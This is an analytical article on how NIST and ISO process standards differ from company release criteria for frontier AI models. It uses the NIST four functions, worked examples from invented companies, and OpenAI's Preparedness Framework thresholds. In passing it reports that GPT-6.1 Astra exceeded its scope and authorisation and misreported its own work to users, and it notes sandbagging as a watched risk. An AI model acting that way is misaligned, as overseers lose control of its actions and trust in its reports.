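# Risk-management standards and release criteria for frontier AI models

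## What process standards and release criteria are

A company that has trained a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, must decide whether to release it. Two kinds of requirement affect that decision. A **process standard** is a document that sets out which risk-management activities an organisation should carry out, such as naming someone responsible for risk, looking for hazards and keeping records, without specifying the result a product must reach. A **release criterion** is a condition that a specific model must meet before its developer makes it available, stated so that the model can fail it. Standards bodies and government agencies write process standards, while the companies that build the models have so far written most of the release criteria.

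### One model held back, the next released

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model, a day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (The Citizen, *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*). The model also fell short in how it reported its own work to users. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) gives the new model's risk levels as "critical" in cybersecurity and "high" in biology, chemistry and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up the development of new AI). In response,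 OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters on dangerous requests.

Judging these decisions involves two separate questions: whether the company managed risk properly, and whether the model is safe enough to release. The public evidence suggests that the company behind GPT-6.1 Astra managed risk properly in at least some respects, since staff ran tests, found a problem and stopped the launch. It also suggests that the model was not safe enough to release. In the remarks that The Citizen quoted, Jain named two behaviours but gave no figures, so outsiders cannot use those remarks to tell how far short the model fell or to check whether GPT-6.2 Astra later met the same threshold.

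An invented example shows how the two questions differ. Suppose that Larch AI has a model that can help people break into computer networks. Before testing, its managers decide to release the model only if testers posing as attackers get such help in at most 2 of 200 attempts with the filters switched on. Larch appoints a risk officer, lists the hazards, hires outside testers, records every result and presents the file to its board. The testers succeed 12 times, so the model is not safe enough to release, even though Larch has managed its risk well.

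A rival, Birch AI, puts nobody in charge of risk, runs no tests and keeps no records. It releases a model that happens to be too weak to help any attacker. An auditor would fail Birch's management on every point. The model would still easily meet Larch's criterion, but only by luck, and Birch would have no way of knowing that. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) states more generally in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) that an organisation that cannot measure a risk properly cannot infer whether the risk is high or low.

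So a good process gives people a reason to believe a test result. It does not settle what result would be good enough.

### Risk tolerance, safeguards and residual risk

NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. **Risk tolerance** is the amount of risk an organisation or society is willing to accept. NIST defines it, in wording adapted from an international vocabulary of risk terms, as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk" in pursuit of its objectives.

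Larch's limit of 2 in 200 is a release criterion, and behind it lies some risk tolerance, but the two are different quantities. The criterion concerns what testers can get out of a model. The tolerance concerns harm in the world. To get from one to the other, Larch needs an estimate of how many people would try and how much damage each success would do. At a success rate of 1 in 100, a hundred single attempts a year would yield about one success, and a hundred thousand would yield about a thousand. The same pass mark is strict in one case and perhaps reckless in the other. (Real attackers would also try more than once, and some would be better at it than the testers.)

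**Safeguards** are measures that reduce the risk from a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), limit who gets access, and protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. **Residual risk** is the risk that remains after these safeguards are in place. A model rated "critical" in cybersecurity can therefore still be released if its developer judges the residual risk acceptable. OpenAI in effect made that judgement when it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

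NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and where no law or industry guideline sets one, NIST tells organisations to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. Under the framework, development and deployment should stop where catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage those risks sufficiently. But the framework includes no measurement for deciding whether this rule applies to a given model, so no model can clearly fail it.

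*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes how the European Commission regulates test kits for conditions such as HIV. The Commission's specification sets the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts should administer the kit, which metrics to record and the thresholds the kit must exceed. A manufacturer can therefore run the experiments and find out whether its kit has failed. This is a fully worked-out release criterion, and it is a useful comparison for anything presented as a release criterion in an AI policy.

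### Rules on means, results and management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) draws a similar distinction. It sorts rules by whether the regulator steps in at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work.

- A rule on means (their term is "technology-based") applies at the acting stage. The regulator names the equipment a firm must install or the steps it must follow.
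- A rule on results ("performance-based") applies to outputs. The regulator caps workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical, say, and lets the firm decide how to stay under the cap.
- A rule on management ("management-based") applies at the planning stage. The regulator requires the firm to identify its hazards, choose controls, monitor them and correct failures, and leaves the content of the plan largely to the firm.

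American food safety regulation shows how a management rule works. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which misses most microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry processors to map each step of production, find each point where they could control a hazard, set a limit for that point, check it on a schedule and keep records. If a batch breaks the limit, the firm must find the cause and keep adulterated products off the market. The department does not choose the limit or approve the firm's plan in advance, but it can later penalise the firm for an inadequate plan or for shipping contaminated food.

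That arrangement matters for AI because it puts a pass-or-fail limit inside a management rule. The government requires a limit, and the firm chooses the number. AI developers' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on severe risk, have much the same structure, except that developers began writing them without being legally required to.

Management rules also differ in whether they require firms to follow their plans or only to write them, which is a much weaker duty. After the 1984 accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people, US regulators required plants to analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures and act on them. The Environmental Protection Agency may inspect without notice to see whether a firm has followed its plan. Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less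 and have a state-authorised planner certify each one, but did not require the firms to carry them out. A lawmaker who requires AI companies to write a safety framework must likewise decide whether to require them to follow it.

Process standards belong in the category of management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer were writing about legal mandates, and NIST's framework is voluntary, but Coglianese and Nash (2006) widened the category to strategies that "require or encourage" firms to plan. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Starobin, 2020) lists "process standards" among its keywords.

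Release criteria are mostly rules on results, but a test before release can measure only a stand-in for the harm a model might cause afterward. Coglianese and Lazer accept stand-ins if they correlate well with the real outcome, and for frontier models that correlation is often disputed. Some release criteria are also rules on means. For example, "Store the weights on systems with these security controls" is a condition that a launch can fail, but it prescribes a measure without specifying how much theft the measure prevents.

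### Which type suits frontier AI

Coglianese and Lazer argue that a rule on results is workable if a government can measure results cheaply, and a rule on means is workable if the firms in a sector operate alike and their technology stays stable. Where neither condition holds, they see the strongest theoretical case for a rule on management, because firms know much more than the regulator about their own operations.

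Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that regulators cannot know in advance which AI designs to prescribe or which outcomes to test for, because AI systems vary widely in design and use and change quickly. They make an exception for narrow uses such as a car's AI-assisted brakes, which regulators can test the same way as any other brakes. They expect performance tests to be harder to apply to general-purpose models, because people use those models in so many ways.

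The argument is persuasive against a single test for everything a model might do, but weaker against a criterion for one named danger, such as help with a cyberattack. Such a criterion is more like the brake test than a general certificate of safety, though the comparison is limited because people try to trick models and don't try to trick brakes. A narrow criterion depends on whether testers can measure that one danger well enough, which may vary by danger. A regulator can also use both types. The meat processors work under a management rule and also face penalties for shipping contaminated food.

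### The four documents at a launch

Someone who reviews a launch will usually have four kinds of document on the desk.

| Document | Who writes it | Does it bind the developer? | What a reviewer finds in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A standards body, or an agency such as NIST | Not by itself | Risk-management activities and a shared vocabulary |
| Company safety framework | The developer | Only as a promise, unless a law obliges the company to keep it | The dangers the company tests for, and the ability levels that trigger safeguards or a halt |
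| Law | A legislature, often with detail from regulators | Yes | Duties, and penalties for breaking them |
| System card | The developer, for a particular model | No; it is a report | Test results and safeguards for that model |

The "binds" column is a simplification, because a voluntary standard can carry considerable legal weight. Pouget and Zuhdi explain that following a standard is optional under the EU's AI Act, but a company that follows one adopted by the European standards bodies enjoys a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They report that the people who write these standards were reluctant to set acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights, because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and civil-rights groups agreed that such decisions belong in the democratic process.

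Company frameworks can also change faster than standards. International standards require consensus, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its own every five years. OpenAI went from a cancelled model to a released successor in under two months, and a company can revise its framework at that pace. This keeps the framework current, but it also lets the company change a test that it wrote itself. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. It found the frameworks more concrete about frontier dangers and the standards more demanding about justifying where a threshold is set.

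System cards supply the evidence for a particular launch, but the developer chooses much of what goes into them. Ziosi and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the frameworks let companies decide how much to disclose, and that some allowed them to redact or summarise information, for instance to protect security or intellectual property.

### From a voluntary framework to binding law

In 2020 Congress directed NIST to produce a risk-management resource for AI, and the agency published its framework in January 2023. The framework covers all types of AI systems in all sectors, and NIST did not write it specifically for frontier models.

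Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to publishing their own frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, later counted 12 developers that had done so, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. It also noted that the frameworks had become similar in outline, but that companies still applied them quite differently.

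Binding laws came next. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, which imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and California followed in 2025 with SB 53, which regulates developers of frontier models.

More recent debate concerns who should set and run the test. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he also called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Under such a law, a developer could no longer waive the criterion by rewriting its own policy.

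## What NIST and ISO standards ask for before a launch

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and several ISO standards offer guidance for release teams. They cover the work around a launch in some detail, but the developer has to set the threshold a model must meet to be released.

### NIST's four functions

NIST divides its AI Risk Management Framework into four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which together contain 72 numbered outcomes ("Map 1.5", for example). Each describes something that should be true of a well-run organisation. NIST says the list is not a checklist and that an organisation may select only some of the outcomes. A company that claims to use the framework may therefore have achieved all 72 or only a handful, so a reviewer has to ask which ones it has achieved.

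Govern concerns the whole organisation. Executives take responsibility for decisions about risk (Govern 2.3), and the organisation uses its risk tolerance to determine how much risk-management effort a system needs (Govern 1.3). It also decides how often to review its risk-management process.

Under Map, the team describes the model's setting by writing down the intended uses, the likely users, the relevant laws and its own assumptions. It also records the organisation's risk tolerance (Map 1.5) and estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, drawing on similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback (Map 5.1). According to NIST, the team should then know enough, before any testing, for "an initial go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system.

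The Measure function covers testing. The team picks metrics for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and documents any risk that it will not or cannot measure (Measure 1.1). Colleagues who did not build the system, or independent assessors, take part in the assessments (Measure 1.3). Test conditions should resemble those in which people will use the system (Measure 2.3).

Under Manage, the team uses the results to decide whether development or deployment should proceed (Manage 1.1) and whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each high-priority risk. It also documents the residual risk to customers and users (Manage 1.4) and keeps a way to switch the system off if its behaviour departs from its intended use (Manage 2.4).

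It is less clear how much safer all this makes a system. In 2023 NIST described evaluations of the framework's effectiveness as future work.

### Tolerance, halting and the decision to proceed

Risk tolerance is one of the parts of the NIST framework that bear most directly on a release. NIST does not set a tolerance level. It expects tolerances to differ between organisations, according to their priorities and resources, and to change over time. It also concedes that while tolerances remain hard to specify, there may be contexts where a risk-management framework is "not yet readily applicable". Frontier models seem a plausible example, though NIST does not name them.

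NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the web edition of the framework's opening chapter, gives two grounds for halting besides catastrophic risk: significant negative impacts are imminent, or severe harms are already occurring. Staff could often establish whether severe harm is already occurring. It is much harder to say when a catastrophic risk is "present", because almost any model that could help with a weapon carries some chance of catastrophe.

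Manage 1.1 is the decision itself, and it comes without grounds for deciding. The nearest thing to a rule is Measure 2.6. Before deployment, the developer demonstrates that the system is safe, that it can fail safely, and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". This can be written as an inequality:

*R* ≤ *T*

Here *R* is the residual risk and *T* is the developer's risk tolerance. NIST supplies the inequality, while the developer estimates *R* from its own tests and chooses *T* under Map 1.5. If *R* exceeds *T*, the developer can add safeguards to reduce *R*, or it can raise *T* by editing a document. The framework contains little to prevent a developer from raising *T*, apart from NIST's instruction that a tolerance be "reasonable" and any law or industry rule that applies.

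NIST defines *R*, the residual risk, in two ways. *Framing Risk* uses ISO's definition, the risk remaining after treatment, whereas Manage 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Suppose filters block 90% of dangerous requests. The risk from the other 10% is residual under ISO's definition, but someone reading Manage 1.4 literally might leave it out because the company has already mitigated the risk of dangerous requests. ISO's wording is therefore safer to use in a release file.

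### What the Generative AI Profile adds

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, does this for models that produce text, images and other content. Like the framework, it is voluntary, and it lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Two are central to frontier safety: easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and lower barriers to cyberattack. The rest include confidently stated falsehoods, leaks of private data and environmental harm.

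The profile suggests actions under each function. One is to "establish minimum thresholds" for performance or assurance criteria. This action, listed as GV-1.3-002 in the Secure Controls Framework (a catalogue that maps security controls to standards), links the thresholds to the developer's "go/no-go" approval of a deployment. The action before it lists factors for sorting systems into risk tiers, including the possibility of malicious use, harm to public safety and new security vulnerabilities.

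This addition matters because a developer that takes the action must have a threshold and consult it before approving a launch. That is close to a release criterion, but NIST leaves the value of the threshold open. It describes a profile as reflecting the "requirements, risk tolerance, and resources of the Framework user".

NIST's list of risks is also becoming dated. The profile covers only risks for which there was empirical evidence in mid-2024 and leaves out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. On biological weapons, it cited research in which language models gave minimal help beyond what a search engine offers. By November 2026 OpenAI was rating GPT-6.2 Astra "high" in both biology and AI self-improvement. The twelve risks on NIST's list include neither self-improvement nor a model exceeding its authorisation, which was one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.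 A team that worked only from the list would have had no particular reason to test for that fault.

### The draft guidance on misuse

The NIST document that comes closest to being written for frontier models is AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The institute, the NIST centre that tests frontier models, later became CAISI and then, in autumn 2026, CAISSI. It uses "dual-use foundation model" to mean a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety.

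The draft covers deliberate misuse, and specifically **marginal risk**, the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. A model adds little marginal risk if a would-be attacker can already get the same help from a textbook. The draft does not cover accidental harms, so it would not have covered GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authorisation.

The institute sets out seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
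2. Plan how to manage it.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk of each deployment.
5. Mitigate that risk before deployment.
6. Monitor for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the organisation manages misuse risk.

It explains why the fourth and fifth objectives are difficult. Harming the public usually requires a series of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Testers cannot fully imitate an attacker, because nobody should build a real weapon to find out whether a model helps. Models that refuse a dangerous request often comply when someone rewords it. The institute warns that its practices cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a model, and it lets developers meet the objectives in whatever way they judge proportionate.

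The first draft, from 2024, contained an explicit release rule. Schuett, Williams and colleagues report in their comments on the draft, also titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, that Practice 2.1 recommended identifying a level of misuse risk that the organisation considers unacceptable. Objective 5 recommended deploying a model only if its misuse risk fell within the organisation's tolerance. This rule applies the inequality from Measure 2.6 to misuse risk alone.

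Schuett and colleagues wanted NIST to change how developers use the rule. They argue that risk estimates are still too unreliable to settle a release by comparing them with a risk threshold. Under their proposal, developers would set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger required safeguards or a halt, and use risk estimates mainly to decide where those thresholds go. A developer could then deploy a model that lacked the dangerous ability, or one that had it but also had adequate safeguards. This is probably an improvement in practice, because testers can measure an ability more reliably than they can forecast harm. But when a model crosses the threshold, somebody must still decide how much risk can remain for its safeguards to count as adequate.

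The same paper asked NIST to recommend safety cases for the most capable models, starting with those trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One benefit the paper cites is that a developer must explain why its measures are sufficient, as well as list them.

Thresholds still drew complaints after the redraft. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy listed them first among five changes it wanted.

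### Which NIST documents are current

In August 2026, NIST's website still carried version 1.0 of the framework, with a notice that a revision was in progress. NIST had earlier promised a formal review with public input no later than 2028. In April 2026, NIST's catalogue still listed the original edition of the Generative AI Profile (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*).

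AI 800-1 has the weakest standing of the three. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* gave 15 March 2025 as the deadline for comments on the second draft. Nine months later, Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, listed no final version. A company that says it follows AI 800-1 should specify which draft.

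### An early trial on GPT-4

In *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*, the Federation of American Scientists compared OpenAI's 2023 release of GPT-4 with NIST's framework, which OpenAI had not claimed to apply. The federation matched the contents of OpenAI's system card to the framework's functions.

Much of it matched. OpenAI had mapped risks by choosing areas where language models had caused harm before or where the stakes seemed high. It had measured them by bringing in more than 50 red-teamers, outside experts who attack a model to find its faults, and by running some quantitative tests on subjects such as self-harm advice. It had managed them by training the model on human ratings of its answers and by altering the original training data. (The federation matched no specific actions to Govern, which an outsider can hardly judge from a system card.)

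It was unclear whether OpenAI had done enough. The system card described remaining failures, including a case in which GPT-4 agreed to write a program that calculated attractiveness from gender and race. The Alignment Research Center, one of the outside testers, called its own testing so far "insufficient for many reasons".

The federation could not settle the point from NIST's text. NIST recommends "regularly" evaluating the costs of failure to inform go/no-go decisions, but it doesn't say how often or what cost is too high. Under Manage 1.1, an organization should determine whether a system achieves its intended purpose, but GPT-4 had no single purpose, and its makers did not expect to know all its uses at release. Under Map 1.1, the organization should understand the settings in which people will use the system, but GPT-4 had too many to describe except very abstractly. GPT-4 is long out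 of date, but NIST has not yet replaced the wording that caused these problems.

### The four ISO documents

ISO, often jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publishes standards that overlap with NIST's framework. Four come up most often in discussions of AI. The descriptions below follow Ziosi and colleagues.

| Document | What it governs | What a release team can take from it |
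|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | The risk-management process, in any organisation | A sequence of steps from setting criteria to treating risks |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | The same process applied to AI | Questions to answer when setting criteria, and a duty to review public information on comparable systems |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | How standards should deal with safety, chiefly the safety of products | Judging risk both before and after safeguards, and an order of preference among safeguards |
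| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system for AI | Company-wide procedures, of which risk management is one part |

In the ISO 31000 process, an organisation first sets its **risk criteria**, which it uses to judge whether a risk matters. It then identifies risks and analyses their causes, likelihood and consequences, and how well existing controls work. Next, it compares the results with the criteria, a step ISO calls risk evaluation. If a risk is too high, the organisation treats it, checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and treats it again if not.

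The term "evaluation" can mislead people who work on AI. To them it means a test of a model, which ISO's scheme places in the analysis step. A company can therefore run many model evaluations without doing any risk evaluation in ISO's sense.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A company's objectives include selling its product, so a late launch counts as a risk alongside harm to the public. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, instead defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. That definition suits a release decision better because it keeps commercial losses out of the safety calculation.

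Guide 51 ranks inherently safe design first among ways of reducing risk, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for users. A rough equivalent for a frontier model would rank leaving dangerous material out of the training data first, then classifiers, then a usage policy.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard that companies can have certified, though a certificate covers the management system and not a particular model.

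### Standards against company frameworks

Ziosi and colleagues compared the standards with five companies' 2025 frameworks and found that the standards were stricter in demanding justification. Under ISO/IEC 23894, for example, an organisation should consider how to define and measure likelihood and consequences, keep those measurements consistent, and handle several risks in combination. The companies seldom explain the thresholds in their frameworks. Anthropic was among the most explicit, saying that it modelled its safety levels loosely on US rules for handling dangerous biological agents, which explains why it has tiers but hardly explains why each tier begins where it does.

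The company thresholds are also only loosely connected to harm. They describe what a model can do, usually in words, and rarely specify how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. It is therefore unclear whether the same tier represents the same amount of risk in two fields, such as cybersecurity and biology. Aviation, by contrast, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,155 years of continuous operation by a single aircraft.

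The standards set out the full cycle of treating a risk, checking the residual risk, and treating it again. Meta assessed residual risk before deciding on deployment, and Microsoft considered whether a model's marginal benefits outweighed that risk. OpenAI was unusual among the companies in setting out how it would choose safeguards and establish that they were sufficient.

The companies did better on testing. Anthropic began with a short assessment and moved to a fuller one if the results warranted it, and Microsoft looked for early signs of a dangerous ability before testing in depth. General risk standards rarely include such triggers for deeper testing. They also rarely include testing by outsiders, which OpenAI's framework mentioned. Some companies also gave the model extra tools during tests, as a real user might. The general standards Ziosi and colleagues examined do not explicitly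 provide for incident reporting, but some of the companies did.

The standards' other weakness is that they are revised slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the IEC can go as long as 12 years between reviews. That is slow for a field in which the Generative AI Profile went out of date in about two years.

The comparison relies on published documents, and its authors acknowledge that companies may do more internally than they disclose. Several of the authors work for standards organisations, and their stated aim was to improve future standards, so they are probably somewhat sympathetic to them. The standards' advantage is also narrow, because a developer that follows ISO 31000 must be able to give reasons for its limit but can still set a lax one. Ziosi and colleagues trace aviation's figure to guidance from the industry's own regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration,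 rather than to ISO 31000.

### A complete file, with the gaps marked

Suppose that Larch AI, the invented company whose model failed a test of help with network break-ins, has achieved all 72 of NIST's outcomes. A reviewer interested in the launch would turn first to these entries in its long file. Bold type marks where Larch had to supply its own limit.

| NIST outcome | What Larch's file contains | Limit |
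|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.5 | Schedule for reviewing the process | **Every three months** |
| Govern 2.3 | Name of the executive responsible | None needed |
| Map 1.1 | Expected users, uses and relevant laws | None needed |
| Map 1.5 | Risk tolerance | **At most 5 extra break-ins a year** |
| Map 5.1 | Estimate of 500 attempted attacks a year, and the likely damage | None needed |
| Measure 1.1 | Chosen metrics, and a note of what Larch cannot measure | None needed |
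| Measure 1.3 | Report from outside testers | None needed |
| Measure 2.3 | Test result: 12 successes in 200 attempts | **At most 2 in 200** |
| Measure 2.6 | Residual risk of about 30 break-ins a year | **The 5 a year from Map 1.5** |
| Manage 1.1 | Decision not to release | **A failed test stops the launch** |
| Manage 1.4 | Residual risks, written up for customers | None needed |
| Manage 2.4 | Procedure for withdrawing a released model | **Three confirmed attacks in a month** |

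If real attackers succeed as often as the testers did, 500 attempts would result in 30 break-ins at the testers' rate of 6%, compared with 5 at Larch's pass mark of 1%.

Hazel AI, another invented company, has a model identical to Larch's, the same test result and an equally complete file. Its documented risk tolerance under Map 1.5 is "at most 50 extra break-ins a year". Its pass mark is therefore 20 in 200, and its model passes. Hazel releases its model while Larch holds its own back, although both have followed every step. A reviewer could argue that 50 break-ins a year is not a "reasonable" tolerance, but NIST's text contains no figure to support the argument.

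The entries in bold are the ones to ask for when reviewing a real launch. If a company says it follows NIST's framework but cannot produce a dated document under Map 1.5, it has no *T* to compare its results with. The date matters because a tolerance written after the test results came in may have been fitted to them.

### Should a general standard set the limit?

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) treats this omission as a defect. It argues that an organisation can comply fully with NIST's framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. ISO certification likewise establishes only that a company followed the right procedures. Aviation regulators, by contrast, issue certificates of airworthiness. Saparning slightly overstates the case in writing that NIST specifies no decision rules, since Measure 2.6 is a decision rule with one quantity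 left unspecified. But as Larch and Hazel show, the value chosen for that quantity can decide the outcome.

The Federation of American Scientists took the opposite view after its GPT-4 exercise. It called the framework's openness "a feature" because NIST had deliberately declined to prescribe a risk tolerance. People may, for example, accept far more risk from a program that judges the tone of writing than from one that supports medical decisions. NIST wrote the framework for both, so any single limit would be too strict for the first or too loose for the second.

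The federation's reply seems right as a defence of the framework itself, and Saparning's own proposal tends to support it. Saparning would score each deployment on five dimensions and refuse permission if any score fell below a threshold. The thresholds would vary by jurisdiction and field, depending on how much risk the law there allows. So Saparning, too, would leave the thresholds out of the general scheme and have someone closer to the use set them, much as aviation does.

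The reply is much weaker as a defence of AI 800-1, which covers one class of model and one class of harm, with separate appendices for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. The uses there do not vary enough to rule out a common limit. The obstacle is measurement, since the institute calls its own methods nascent and Schuett and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet estimate the risk well enough to compare it with a number. This is a good reason to be cautious about writing a figure for expected harm into a standard, but a weaker reason for leaving out test conditions or a pass mark for a named ability, since testers can measure abilities more directly. The federation also urged NIST to go beyond the framework by developing concrete metrics and benchmarks, and urged Congress to fund the work.

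## How companies write release criteria

Companies that build frontier models have written the kind of test that NIST and ISO leave out, but only for a few severe dangers. Under most of their frameworks, a company whose model has a certain dangerous ability must have certain safeguards before going further. Such a rule constrains the company more when it precisely describes the ability, the safeguards and what happens if the safeguards are missing.

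### Five steps from a duty to a test

The rule on help with biological weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes all the steps needed to turn a general duty into a test.

1. Choose a harm. OpenAI covers only severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
2. Describe how a model could contribute. Someone with basic technical training gets enough help from the model to make a known biological weapon.
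3. Set a capability threshold. The model counts as "High" if it gives such a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021.
4. Name the safeguards that the threshold triggers. OpenAI must protect the model against theft and, before releasing it outside the company, against misuse.
5. State what happens if the safeguards are missing. OpenAI does not deploy the model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

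In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe steps 3 and 4 as a pair of thresholds. When a measure of the risk reaches the first threshold, a measure of the safeguards must reach the second. They also want companies to show, by modelling how the harm would occur, that safeguards at that level keep the residual risk within the company's tolerance.

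OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger only if there is a plausible route to severe harm and a way to measure the ability involved. The harm must also be one that existing tools could not cause, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Some dangers are hard to measure. OpenAI put nuclear weapons on a watch list, partly because nobody can fully study them outside classified settings. Sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a test than it would in real use, is on the same list. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authorisation also has no threshold of its own. The closest item in the framework is "instruction alignment", one of several claims OpenAI can make when it argues that its safeguards are adequate.

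Step 3 cannot be tested as written, because staff cannot observe "meaningful" assistance directly. OpenAI therefore uses automated tests that cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from idea to release, including questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. It sets an "indicative threshold" for such tests in advance. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software, and treat the score as a lower bound on the help an attacker could get.

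If a model scores above the indicative threshold, the result goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders that can order deeper study by outside experts or in a laboratory. The group then makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" about whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. For step 4, staff choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach, and the group decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

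OpenAI's procedure contains numbers, but its final decision rule does not. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, praised the new version's clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objected that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is largely right about what an outsider can enforce. The framework probably has more force inside the company, because staff have to write down the capability results and the case for the safeguards before leadership decides.

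### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets two levels for each of the three dangers it tracks.

| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice make a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole engineering process without human help once connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
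| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

In OpenAI's framework, a High rating broadly means that a model makes an existing danger much worse, while Critical means that it creates a new kind of danger. The requirements for a given rating also differ between risk categories. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside OpenAI, and safeguards against malicious customers before release. For a model rated High in self-improvement, the framework specifically requires only security controls.

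At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard". This is the strictest consequence in the document, and it is unusual because it depends on a standard that OpenAI had not yet written.

One of OpenAI's Critical thresholds includes a measurement. A model meets it if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and it would come very late for a release decision, because the company would have to let the dangerous acceleration run for months to confirm it. The alternative criterion, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could give an earlier warning, but whether a model meets it is much easier to dispute.

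The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas its previous policy had barred the release of anything above "medium" risk. Fortune's summary omits the framework's conditions, which require OpenAI to confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

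Despite these limits, the clause makes OpenAI's criterion depend partly on the conduct of its least careful competitor. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. If one company released a model with poor filters, every rival with a similar clause could lower its own requirements to just above that level and still truthfully say that it was more careful than the first company.

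### Outcomes and numeric limits

Like OpenAI's rule, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* makes release depend on both a model's abilities and its safeguards. Its "critical capability levels" are the levels of ability at which a model without added protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Under the September 2025 version, the company prepares a safety case before it externally releases a model that has reached one of these levels, and releases the model only if it judges that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

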